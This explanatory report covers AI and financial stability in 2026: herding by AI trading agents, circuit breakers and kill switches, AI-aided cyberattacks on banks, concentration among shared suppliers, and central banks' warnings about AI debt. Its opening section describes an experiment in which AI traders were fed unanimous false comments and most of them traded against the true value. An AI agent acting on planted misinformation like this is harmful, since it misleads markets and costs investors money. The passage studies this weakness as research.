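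Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in one asset, whose true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They mixed AI traders with traders who bought and sold at random. The more AI traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. When AI did all the trading, the price differed from the true value by an average of about 1.3 to 2.1 points, depending on the model. Acting alike helped here because the AI traders had good information.

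The researchers also gave every agent eight comments per round, all falsely claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. An agent that believed them would think an asset worth $120 was worth about $92–96, and would sell at $100 when it should buy. In a market of only AI traders, the average gap between price and value grew to five to seven times the gap with random traders. The share of orders that pushed the price towards the true value fell from 100% with neutral comments to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

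The test was very harsh because the comments were unanimous, appeared in every round and told the agents to trade on the lower figure. No agent could phone the company or consult another source. Each simulated market also contained only one AI model, so the test could not show how much a mixture of models would help.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that using different models does not by itself stop herding, and that the agents also need independent surroundings. A firm that switched to another supplier's model but kept the same news feed would still be exposed to the same false story.

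*Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) describes how such a story could move prices. If one unverified post makes many similar agents trade in the same direction within seconds, their combined orders are too large for a market maker to offset. The study did not model how the agents' own orders would affect the price, so its results cannot show how many agents it would take to cause a crash.

### From the laboratory to a market

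These experiments are better evidence of how language models reason than of how markets would behave. Hansen and Lee's traders bought or sold one unit at a time, could not choose to wait a week, and had no lenders who could force them to sell. A real firm would combine a language model with its own data, limits on losses and staff who can overrule it. Differences in these between firms could make their trades less alike, but similar loss limits could make them sell together.

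*Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) reports experiments in laboratory markets with feedback, where each model's decisions affected the others. In Hansen and Lee's summary, the models were not strictly rational, but their answers varied less than people's. That fits the concern that AI trading systems would react alike, although this evidence too comes from a simplified market.

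Another problem is that the models Hansen and Lee studied were already several generations old by November 2026. The two economists caution that their findings may not predict how later models behave.

In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are building a more realistic test, a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers. They plan to compare the models with simpler rule-based traders, find out what makes the models' behaviour correlated and see whether that correlation amplifies stress. The project was still under way in June.

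### Breeden's proposal and how a circuit breaker works

Breeden also wants that research to explore possible safeguards. At the ECB's forum in Sintra, Portugal, on 30 June 2026, she asked whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would "limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". She also asked whether firms could build public policy goals into their agents' objectives. She did not propose a specific rule.

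Breeden's main warning was that AI agents responding alike could "amplify volatility in stress". The press made her sound more alarmed. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, came from her description of a guardrail's purpose.

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading after a large price move. In the United States, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the loss reaches 13%, except near the end of the day. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The index closed at 7,592 on 12 November, so a fall to about 7,061 on the next trading day would have triggered the first pause. Separate rules pause trading in individual shares.

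A trading pause would help if AI agents were selling because of a false report. The company could deny the report, firms could correct their agents or switch them off, and buyers would have time to notice that shares had become cheap. Exchanges usually restart trading with an auction, which collects orders and matches them at one price, so the first sellers back don't have to accept whatever bid is available.

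But Hansen and Lee argue that while circuit breakers can curb herding when traders copy each other against their own interests, they do much less when selling is justified. AI companies' shares would fall again once trading resumed if their profits had really collapsed, or if the false report was still circulating and nobody had changed the agents. A 15-minute pause would have achieved nothing in the simulation by Ross and colleagues, because the misleading comments never stopped.

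Some large falls also don't reach the thresholds. In the 2010 Flash Crash, trading algorithms briefly erased nearly $1 trillion of US market value without triggering the market-wide breaker, which then required a larger drop. The market could still fall 6% a day for three days, a total loss of 17%, without reaching today's lower threshold.

Many assets don't trade on an exchange that can stop all trading at once. In *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, a speech at the same forum, senior IMF official Adrian (2026) warned that circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well in private, fragmented or over-the-counter markets, where buyers and sellers deal directly with each other. Most bonds trade over the counter. A halt in share trading could also lead leveraged funds to sell Treasuries instead.

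A kill switch can be more precise, because it can stop one firm's or one system's trading and leave the rest of the market open. To use it against a faulty language model, however, regulators would have to know which firms relied on that model. They would also have to find other buyers if AI agents had been doing most of the trading. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), a paper for the Fed's annual Jackson Hole conference, calls for segmented markets that preserve a human fallback. Trading could then move to the human market if regulators had to switch the agents off, but people would have to keep trading there in quiet times too, even if the AI-run market offered better prices.

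## How AI-assisted cyberattacks could become a financial crisis

A cyberattack that stopped one large bank for a day would probably cause delays and some emergency borrowing. It could grow into a financial crisis if it lasted longer, hit a supplier that many banks share, or left people unsure whether the bank's records were right. AI makes attacks easier to prepare. It also means banks have to fix more security flaws in less time, and rushed fixes can cause outages.

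樊 reports that mentions of cyberattacks, AI and higher long-term interest rates in the Fed's survey increased the most between spring and autumn. In the autumn survey, cyberattacks came up both under AI and as a separate answer.

The survey asked about harm to the way the financial system works, which may be why contacts thought a cyberattack could be among the most damaging shocks, though the press accounts don't give their reasons. A successful attack can stop people and companies from making payments. It can also hit a bank with plenty of capital and good loans, so the usual measures of a bank's strength give little warning.

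### From a failed computer to a shortage of cash

In its May edition, the Federal Reserve described how a cyber event at one institution could make assets harder to trade, weaken investors' and depositors' confidence, and force asset sales. These problems start when payments fail to arrive.

Suppose five banks each start the day with $2 billion in their central bank accounts and send $1 billion to each of the others. Every bank receives $4 billion during the day, which lets it pay out $4 billion from a starting balance of $2 billion. One morning, an attack leaves Bank A able to receive payments but not send them.

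| Billions of dollars | Normal day | Bank A cannot send | All five banks stop sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments made | 20 | 16 | 0 |
| Bank A's cash at the end of the day | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Each other bank's cash at the end of the day | 2 | 1 | 2 |

In the middle column, nobody has lost any money, because Bank A still owes the $4 billion and can pay it once its computers work. But the other four banks have half the cash they expected, and a second day like this would leave them with none. A cautious bank that saw its balance falling would hold back its payments until others had paid. If all four did that, they would hold back $16 billion of payments on top of the $4 billion the attack blocked, and all payments would stop.

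In 2020, the economists Thomas Eisenbach, Anna Kovner and Michael Junho Lee estimated that an attack on any one of the five most active banks in the US payment network would affect 38% of the network on average. They also estimated that the disruption would be far worse if other banks hoarded cash.

The shortage can then spread beyond the banks. A hedge fund with its cash at Bank A might miss a margin call, and its lender could sell the fund's Treasuries even though the fund had the money. Employers could also miss payroll.

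Depositors may not be able to tell whether a bank is failing or just having computer problems, and they have reason to withdraw their money if they expect others to. They can't withdraw money online from a bank whose systems are down, so the first withdrawals might hit healthy banks that seem similar. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, has considered a scenario in which people lose confidence in smaller institutions more gradually, according to Cyprus Mail's *CBC urges stronger cyber resilience amid AI risks* (2026). Another of its scenarios involves coordinated attacks on payment, clearing and settlement systems. The ESRB also warned that misinformation could make the effects of an attack worse.

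### Where the sequence can stop

Bank A could end the trouble the same day by restoring its systems from a clean copy. If it couldn't, the other four banks could stop sending it money. Their total payments would fall from $16 billion to the $12 billion they pay each other, but each would finish the day with its full $2 billion and could make the same payments the next day. Bank A's customers would have to wait for their money, though they couldn't have used it anyway while the bank was offline.

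The central bank could also lend the four banks $1 billion each. A similar loan worked in November 1985, when a software fault at the Bank of New York left it paying for government securities that it could not deliver to buyers. The bank borrowed more than $20 billion from the New York Fed and repaid it the next day. It was solvent and had good collateral, so the fault cost it some interest and did little harm to anyone else.

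Emergency lending works much less well if an attack has altered the bank's records. The bank might not know what it owed or which securities it owned, so the Fed could not judge its collateral. Restoring yesterday's copy would erase the record of today's payments, and if the damage had begun weeks earlier, the copy might be wrong too. Such an attack is the most convincing case for the contacts' view that a cyberattack could be among the worst shocks, because money alone would not solve the problem. Banks can protect themselves by keeping offline copies that an intruder cannot reach and by practising how to rebuild customers' accounts from them.

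### What AI changes

The Fed's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, spoke in April 2026 about Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic that finds flaws in software. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman (2026) explained that a company can use such a model to find and fix its own flaws, and a criminal can use it to find flaws to exploit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, had called in the largest banks that month to discuss the model.

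Bowman also reported that banks of all sizes were worried about getting access to Mythos, which Anthropic had initially restricted. Limiting access keeps a powerful tool from attackers, but also from small banks that want to check their own systems. Those banks have to rely on their software suppliers to find flaws before attackers do.

The restriction may have helped for only a few months. *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn, 2026, with three co-authors), a European Central Bank special feature, examines this question. Chinese models matched Mythos on simpler cybersecurity tests four months after its release, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026). Many Chinese models are cheap, and users can download and modify them, so their developers cannot easily stop criminals from using them. However, only the most advanced models could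 pass the harder tests, which are probably a better guide to attacks on a well-defended bank.

By late August, Insurance Business' *The Fed just doubled its AI risk warning* (2026) was calling frontier AI "the single most immediate threat to the global financial system". The ECB feature makes the narrower claim that attackers may have an advantage, at least in the near term, because cheap AI agents lower the cost of an attack while banks must pay for the best models, follow rules on their use and wait longer for decisions.

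Time matters as much as cost. Suppose attackers need 30 days to exploit a newly published flaw, and a bank takes 20 days to test and install the fix, leaving 10 days to spare. If AI cuts the attackers' time to five days, the bank is exposed for 15 days, and it would have to work four times as fast to avoid any exposure. The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) calls this the "collapse of defensive time buffers".

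A bank that installs software fixes faster has less time to test them. If it installs 1,000 fixes a year and one in 1,000 causes an outage, it has one outage a year from fixes. If AI triples the number of fixes and rushed testing triples the failure rate, it has nine outages a year, even if no one attacks it.

In the long run, AI could help defenders more than attackers. Once a supplier fixes a flaw, every customer can install the same fix, and developers can use AI to check new software before they release it. Banks would benefit more slowly than most companies because many still depend on decades-old programs that are hard to change safely.

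Records of past attacks can't show whether attackers or defenders are ahead. The database behind the ECB feature covers publicly reported attacks that had a political dimension or involved critical infrastructure, and it omits many ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Its compilers also widened their criteria in February 2023, which may explain part of the later increase in recorded attacks. The tests of AI models are better evidence that attackers' tools have improved, but they don't show how often an attack on a real bank would succeed.

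### Many banks, few suppliers

About one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began at an outside supplier, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026). A fairly small share of the major incidents were malicious, so ordinary faults deserve at least as much attention as hackers. But in a count of incidents, a fault at a supplier to hundreds of banks counts the same as a fault at one small bank.

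Suppose 100 banks each run their own systems, and each has a 2% chance of a serious outage in a given year. On average, two banks a year have an outage, almost never at the same time, and the other 98 can carry on. Now suppose all 100 move to one supplier, whose better security lowers the chance of an outage to 0.5%. The average falls to 0.5 bank outages a year, but any outage stops all 100 banks at once. Emergency lending would then achieve little, because the banks could not send the borrowed money to anyone.

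Sharing a supplier can therefore make each bank safer while making the financial system more fragile. The Fed noted in May that an attack on a critical supplier would probably have greater effects if customers had few substitutes. A bank can hire a second supplier, but moving millions of accounts takes months unless the bank has prepared, and keeping two systems ready is expensive.

In a speech on 16 November, the ECB's Vujčić said that supplier concentration and AI's cyber capabilities both carried systemic risks (trend.at's *EZB-Vize warnt vor wachsenden Cyberrisiken durch KI*, 2026). The ESRB wants operators of important payment and settlement systems to review their defences thoroughly, and supervisors to make sure those systems are adequately protected (Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions*, 2026).

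Bowman, by contrast, emphasized that the Fed's guidance on managing outside suppliers had been vague for too long and should not stop banks from using new technology. The Fed and two other bank regulators had already clarified that their guidance on financial models does not apply to generative or agentic AI. Simpler rules could help a small bank obtain better defensive tools, which would ease the access problem she described. But each bank judges only its own contract, so even a careful one has little reason to consider how many others have chosen the same supplier, a number that only a regulator looking across all the banks can see.

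Bowman also chairs a committee of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks and regulators. It was preparing a report on sound practices for adopting AI, and she suggested that countries consider making their cybersecurity expectations more consistent. A bank that operates in ten countries may use the same supplier in all of them, so a gap in one country's supervision could affect the bank's operations in the other nine.

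### The outages of November 2026

The Fed published its report during a week of unusually prominent computer failures. Between 11 and 17 November, faults hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). Microsoft's outage interrupted email and workplace tools worldwide, the aviation agency's outage grounded aircraft for hours, and some bank customers faced delays.

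The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. The known explanations are consistent with that. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that Microsoft blamed its outage partly on a failure during a server upgrade, and the company said AI was not the cause. A cyberattack breached an unclassified CIA system that month, but that was a separate incident.

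A cluster like this can happen by chance. If organisations this prominent average one such outage a week, and the outages are independent, about one year in six will contain a week with five or more. The weekly rate is only an assumption. Clusters also look more striking because people notice small faults more readily after a big one.

Still, outages can have a common cause without an attacker. Companies and government agencies are hurrying to fix flaws that AI tools have found, and the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such patching. This is good evidence that rushed patching can bring down an important system, but it comes from only one of the five outages.

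None of the outages became a financial crisis. Even a fault at JPMorgan, the largest US bank, did not set off a chain of missed payments and withdrawals. This offers some reassurance about short, accidental failures, which end when staff undo a change or repair a server and usually leave the records intact.

A deliberate attack would be harder to contain. An attacker could choose a day when markets were already falling, attack several banks at once, or attack again after the first repair. Microsoft's outage also affected the email and video calls that many banks would use to coordinate their response. If a bank's payment system and email failed on the same morning, its treasurer might have to phone other banks to explain why their money had not arrived.

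## How other central banks, officials and critics responded

The European Central Bank and the Bank of England published stability reports within two weeks of the Fed's. Both banks agree with the Fed that AI companies' borrowing is making the financial system more fragile. They differ over how much the companies have promised to pay, and even more over what regulators should do.

| | Federal Reserve, 13 November | ECB, 18 November | Bank of England, 26 November |
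|---|---|---|---|
| Valuations | Elevated, partly because of enthusiasm for AI | Dependent on very ambitious earnings expectations | Still stretched on some measures after recent falls |
| AI companies' commitments | More than $3 trillion outside the balance sheets of seven firms | More than $4 trillion outside the balance sheets of eight firms | More than $4 trillion, including reported debt |
| Its own institutions | Large banks have nearly $1 trillion at stake but are sound | Banks have no material exposure; some funds are weaker | UK banks are resilient |
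| Action | Close monitoring | Tighter rules for funds; keep banks' capital buffers | Lower capital requirements for some banks; watch how the system copes if AI sentiment worsens |

The three central banks' similar warnings are weaker evidence than they would be if the banks had reached them independently. The Fed and the ECB used many of the same company filings, and officials from all three banks meet regularly in international bodies.

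### Why the totals differ

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* that the ECB's estimate covers the seven companies in the Fed's count plus Anthropic. The two central banks also used different methods, so Anthropic may not account for the whole gap between their estimates. Including Anthropic probably adds some double counting, because cloud companies lease buildings to supply the computing that Anthropic has promised to buy.

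The Bank of England's total includes both commitments and the debt that hyperscalers already report, so its figure for commitments alone would be lower, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Adding the roughly $800 billion of reported debt to the Fed's $3 trillion gives almost the same total as the Bank of England's, while adding it to the ECB's figure would give nearly $5 trillion.

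The estimates of new borrowing look even further apart, mostly because the Bank of England and the Fed divide fairly similar amounts of AI debt by different totals. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies. The Fed puts advanced computing at about 31% of such debt. The Bank of England's percentage implies a market of about $3.8 trillion, which must include banks and probably companies around the world. The Fed left out financial companies, and its percentage implies a market of about $1.2 trillion.

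The Bank of England found that the AI industry, including chipmakers and data-centre operators, is borrowing more than the governments of some large advanced economies, including the UK. It thinks this may be helping to push up interest rates worldwide. If the industry's borrowing raised rates by a tenth of a percentage point, a government that refinanced $1 trillion of debt would pay an extra $1 billion a year in interest, even if every AI company repaid its loans.

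### The ECB's comparison with subprime lending

The Fed compared the data-centre boom with the telecom boom of the 1990s. The ECB went further and wrote that the rapid move to debt "invokes historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles". *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* (Colliander, 2026) notes that the ECB stopped short of calling AI a bubble.

The argument appears in a short chapter, *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga, 2026, with five co-authors). The ECB economists see five features of the years before 2008 in the AI boom:

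- Companies have obligations that work like debt but do not appear as debt.
- Some revenue comes from customers that the seller helped to finance.
- Bond investors may not trust the credit ratings.
- Loans last longer than the chips they pay for.
- Borrowing is building up outside the banks.

On the first point, the economists call the payments that hyperscalers have promised "debt-like in economic terms", because data-centre owners borrow against them. They expect that if earnings disappoint, the full debt will gradually move onto the hyperscalers' balance sheets and weaken their credit ratings. They are right about guarantees, but leases will move onto the balance sheets as the data centres open, however well the companies are doing.

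Lichtenberg compares this with December 2007, when Citigroup took back $49 billion of assets from off-balance-sheet investment vehicles it had set up. The two cases are more alike in their accounting than in their risk of a run. Citigroup's vehicles had financed long-term assets with short-term loans, and they ran into trouble because lenders stopped renewing those loans. A 15-year lease doesn't give the landlord's lenders a right to demand their money back at short notice.

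The circular deals also affect profits. Alphabet and Amazon report gains in "other income" when the value of their stakes in Anthropic rises, according to a footnote in the ECB chapter. If a company worth $2.5 trillion earns $100 billion, including $20 billion of such gains, its shares trade at 25 times earnings, but at about 31 times earnings without the gains. Analysts usually leave these gains out of their forecasts, so they should distort the Fed's forward ratio less than they distort reported profits.

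Colliander reports new evidence that investors now demand a higher yield from hyperscalers than from other companies with the same credit rating, especially on long-term bonds. The ECB thinks investors may consider the ratings too generous. The higher yields could also reflect the quantity of bonds. Hyperscalers have sold more than $200 billion of them in the US market this year, and a fund that can put only 3% of its money into one company has to stop buying when it reaches that limit, however safe the company is.

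The ECB also found that most hyperscalers spent more on capital investment in 2026 than their businesses generated in cash. Van Nieuwerburgh had forecast the same for the five largest combined.

### Who would lose money in Europe

The ECB considers AI share prices vulnerable to weak earnings, a shortage of financing or competition from cheaper AI models, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026). Cheaper models would hurt the companies that sell expensive ones. The effect of cheaper models on data centres is less clear, since customers might use much more AI if it cost less.

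ECB staff also expect companies listing on US stock markets to raise about $212 billion in 2026, up from $44 billion in 2025, which would be on course to pass the dotcom boom's record relative to the size of the US economy. Such surges have often come near market peaks, perhaps because owners like to sell when shares are overpriced. But there have been only a few surges, and much of this one comes from a few very large companies such as SpaceX, which listed in June.

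Euro area banks have little direct exposure. In September, 2.2% of their loans were non-performing, a record low. In the foreword to the ECB's review, Vice-President Boris Vujčić writes that banks' strong links with other financial firms could still hurt them.

Those other firms hold much more. US technology and AI companies make up 16% to 26% of the shares that euro area non-banks own. If those companies' shares fell by 30%, the non-banks' equity holdings would lose 5% to 8% of their value, assuming nothing else fell. An investment fund without debts could easily survive that loss, but its investors would be poorer. Vujčić noted in a speech that households are putting a growing share of their savings into such funds (The Brussels Times, *European Central Bank warns rush toward AI could prove costly for investors*, 2026).

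European investors also lend to the companies. Hyperscalers had about €40 billion of euro bonds outstanding in August, a small amount compared with their dollar debt. But they account for nearly 8% of investment-grade euro bonds with more than ten years to run, so a fund that tracked all of those bonds would have that share of its money in a few American technology companies, whatever its manager thought of AI.

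Both European central banks worry about government debt alongside AI. According to the summary of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report*, the two risks could occur together because AI financing links markets that used to be more separate. This autumn, some hedge funds cut their borrowing, which helped push up French government bond yields. The ten-year yield passed 5% in October for the first time since 2002. Effects on other markets, including British government bonds, were limited. The episode supports the Fed's concern about hedge funds' leverage, though AI did not cause the selling.

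### What the European central banks propose

The ECB had been discussing AI risks before the Fed's report, including in a 1 October speech titled *Where AI risks meet*. Vujčić made the most specific proposals in Frankfurt on 16 November, the same day Barr spoke in Milan. Morningstar's *ECB Urges Overhauls to Protect Financial System From AI, Government Debt* (2026) describes three groups of measures.

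Investment funds should let customers withdraw only as fast as the fund can sell its assets. If a fund's bonds take a month to sell, a 30-day notice period would remove most of the reason for customers to rush to withdraw, although those who valued quick access might choose another fund.

Money market funds should hold more cash that they can actually use in a crisis.

Vujčić suggested considering limits on hedge funds' leverage, or minimum margins and haircuts on their loans. A haircut is the difference between the value of a fund's collateral and the amount it can borrow. Raising the haircut from 2% to 5% reduces the bonds a fund can hold with $2 of its own money from $100 to $40. Regulators can apply a minimum haircut to lenders, so it also affects funds they do not supervise. But a European rule might move the loans to New York, which is a good reason to agree on one internationally.

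On 2 December, Vujčić supported keeping capital buffers for banks and limits on household borrowing in place, with room to adjust them, according to EconoTimes' *ECB’s Vujčić Warns as AI Valuations and Fiscal Imbalances Cloud Outlook* (2026).

The Bank of England, by contrast, plans to lower capital requirements for some domestic banks, which could allow them to lend up to £175 billion more, according to Radar Digital's *BoE warns about AI debt and proposes reducing capital requirements* (2026). It sounds odd to ask banks for less capital in the same report that warns of a more fragile system. The Bank would argue that UK banks have proved resilient and that the main AI risks lie elsewhere. That argument is fair for direct losses but weaker for hedge funds, because the Bank itself warns that funds selling assets in a severe crisis could pass the stress back to the banks that finance them.

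It also wants financial firms to adopt encryption that quantum computers cannot break, and to avoid depending on a single cloud provider, 中财网 reports.

Neither European central bank opposes AI investment. Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, said on 9 November that this investment was helping the British economy hold up better than expected. He saw risks to financial stability if markets had overvalued the returns, profits arrived late or the public lost trust in AI (EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability*, 2026).

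### The debate in Washington

The US Treasury had set out its priorities in May, six months before the Fed's report. On 19 May it held a meeting on AI and financial stability with banks, insurers, asset managers, technology firms and regulators. According to the US Treasury's *AI Innovation Series* (2026), the participants mostly discussed growth, jobs and competition with other countries, and thought AI had not yet had a material effect on unemployment. The account contains nothing about data-centre debt.

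At the meeting, banks and technology firms asked for lighter or clearer rules. They wanted regulators to judge AI by its results and hold it to no stricter standards than people doing the same work. Some wanted supervisors to treat a bank's effective use of AI as reducing its risk. That is reasonable for a tool that catches fraud, but it would be a poor basis for lower capital requirements, because better fraud detection does not make a data-centre loan safer.

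Participants also asked for better ways to verify identity and for a discussion of who is liable when an AI agent makes a purchase or payment. Both requests bear directly on Barr's concerns about agents. If a bank had to refund every transfer that an agent made by mistake, it would probably check agents much more carefully, and might refuse to deal with them.

The discussions were meant to inform recommendations from the Treasury and the Financial Stability Oversight Council on removing barriers to innovation. The Council also has an AI working group, which was told to look for ways AI could promote stability while monitoring the risks. This emphasis differs clearly from the ECB's, but all of this predates the Fed's November figures, so it is not evidence of how the administration reacted to them.

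In Congress, Foster's questions about AI-driven bank runs also came before the Fed's report, and they concerned deposits rather than data-centre debt.

The Fed's own leaders stress different points. Kevin Warsh, the Board's chair, has emphasised that AI could raise productivity, while Jefferson and Cook have promised closer scrutiny of AI companies' funding. Bowman, who wants to make it easier for banks to adopt AI, has more influence over bank oversight than Barr because she is vice chair for supervision.

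### What the Fed can do itself

The Fed has strong powers over large banks and weak ones over most of the other firms in its report.

| Risk | What the Fed can do | Who else decides |
|---|---|---|
| Bank loans to data centres | Set capital rules, run stress tests, examine banks | Other federal bank regulators |
| Hedge funds' borrowing | Examine the banks that lend to them | The markets regulators, the SEC and CFTC |
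| Life insurers' AI debt | Little, unless the insurer's group owns a bank | State insurance regulators |
| Commitments outside balance sheets | Collect and publish figures | The SEC and the board that sets accounting standards |
| Runs by AI agents | Lend to banks, set FedNow's payment limit | Other bank regulators; Congress, for deposit insurance |
| Shared technology suppliers | Examine the services they provide to banks | Other federal bank regulators |

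The Fed could use the countercyclical capital buffer to make large banks hold extra capital of up to 2.5% of their risk-weighted assets. At 1%, a bank with $1 trillion of such assets would need another $10 billion. Banks would normally have a year to comply, so the Fed would have to act well before a crisis. It adopted its framework for using the buffer in 2016 and kept the buffer at zero until at least 2025. The buffer also cannot single out data-centre loans, since a bank would need more capital against its mortgages too.

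A stress test is more precise. The Fed could write a scenario in which AI shares halve, large tenants stop paying and data centres lose 40% of their value. Each bank would have to estimate its combined losses on loans to developers, private credit funds and utilities. That would address the main weakness of the $1 trillion total, which does not show how many of the loans would go bad at once.

The Fed can also limit borrowing to buy shares. Since 1974 it has generally required investors to put up half the price of shares they buy on credit. It could raise that to 60% or 70%, but large funds can use derivatives to get around the limit, which does not cover Treasuries. Higher interest rates would discourage all kinds of borrowing, but they would also hurt many people who have nothing to do with AI.

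The Fed would need the Treasury's help to supervise a large insurer such as Athene. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, which the Treasury secretary chairs, can place a non-bank company under Fed supervision if two-thirds of its voting members agree, including the secretary. The council did this to three insurers and a finance company after the 2008 crisis. One of the insurers, MetLife, got out by winning in court, and the last of the four companies left Fed supervision in 2018.

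Once a panic starts, the Fed can make emergency loans to firms other than banks, but only with the Treasury secretary's approval and through a programme open to many borrowers. It could not legally design a rescue for one data-centre company.

None of the three central banks limited AI lending in its November report. The Fed's call for close monitoring was milder than the other responses, except for Britain's cut in capital requirements. The most direct US check on AI debt was the NAIC's review of insurers' data-centre holdings, which began before the Fed's report.

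### How investors and critics reacted

Share prices fell steeply in the week after the Fed's report. Morningstar reports that companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion of market value and then recovered part of it. The loss equaled about 5% of the value of all US public equities at the end of 2025.

The Fed should not be credited with this. Nvidia was due to publish its first results since Huang's resignation on 17 November, the ECB issued its own warning on 18 November, and Anthropic was due to start trading on 19 November. Much of what the Fed wrote about debt was already in company filings. The Bank of England found that hedge funds had amplified recent market moves by cutting their borrowing, but that little damage had spread to other markets. Those moves are a better test of the Fed's concerns than Nvidia's fall on 12 November, because they involved many more companies.

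The best case that the warnings sound too alarming starts with the $3 trillion figure. Cape Fear Advisors argues that readers have mistaken an undiscounted maximum for a debt. This is a convincing criticism of the headlines, but less so of the Fed, which attached the same qualifications to its figure. Williams argues more broadly that companies with very high earnings can manage more debt. He spoke in August, before the ECB reported that most hyperscalers were spending more than they brought in. His argument still holds if they are able and willing to cut spending.

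Joao Gomes, a finance professor at the Wharton School, made the opposite case in August, arguing that the Fed knows too little to be reassuring. Gomes (2026), in *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom*, accepts Warsh's point about productivity but sees complexity and financial innovation as the new challenge for a central bank that had recently underestimated inflation. In its November report, the Fed partly addresses this concern by counting public debt and estimating the big banks' exposure. But it acknowledges that the amount of AI debt in private credit is hard to measure, so his criticism still holds there. If the Fed doesn't know which funds hold the riskiest loans, it can't know how many of them have borrowed to buy those loans.

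The ECB economists make the strongest version of this argument because they show how several weaknesses could appear together. A downturn could bring guarantees onto the companies' balance sheets, lower their ratings and reveal that some of their revenue had depended on their own money. The economists' comparison with subprime lending is least convincing on whether holders of the debt would have to sell it quickly, which was the most important question in 2008.

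Something similar happened in July 2026, when the American hedge fund Situational Awareness nearly collapsed after borrowing to bet on AI, and its assets fell from about $45 billion to $10 billion, Colliander reports. The fund's investors suffered, but the financial system kept working. A fund several times larger, or several such funds with the same lenders, would have tested the system more severely.
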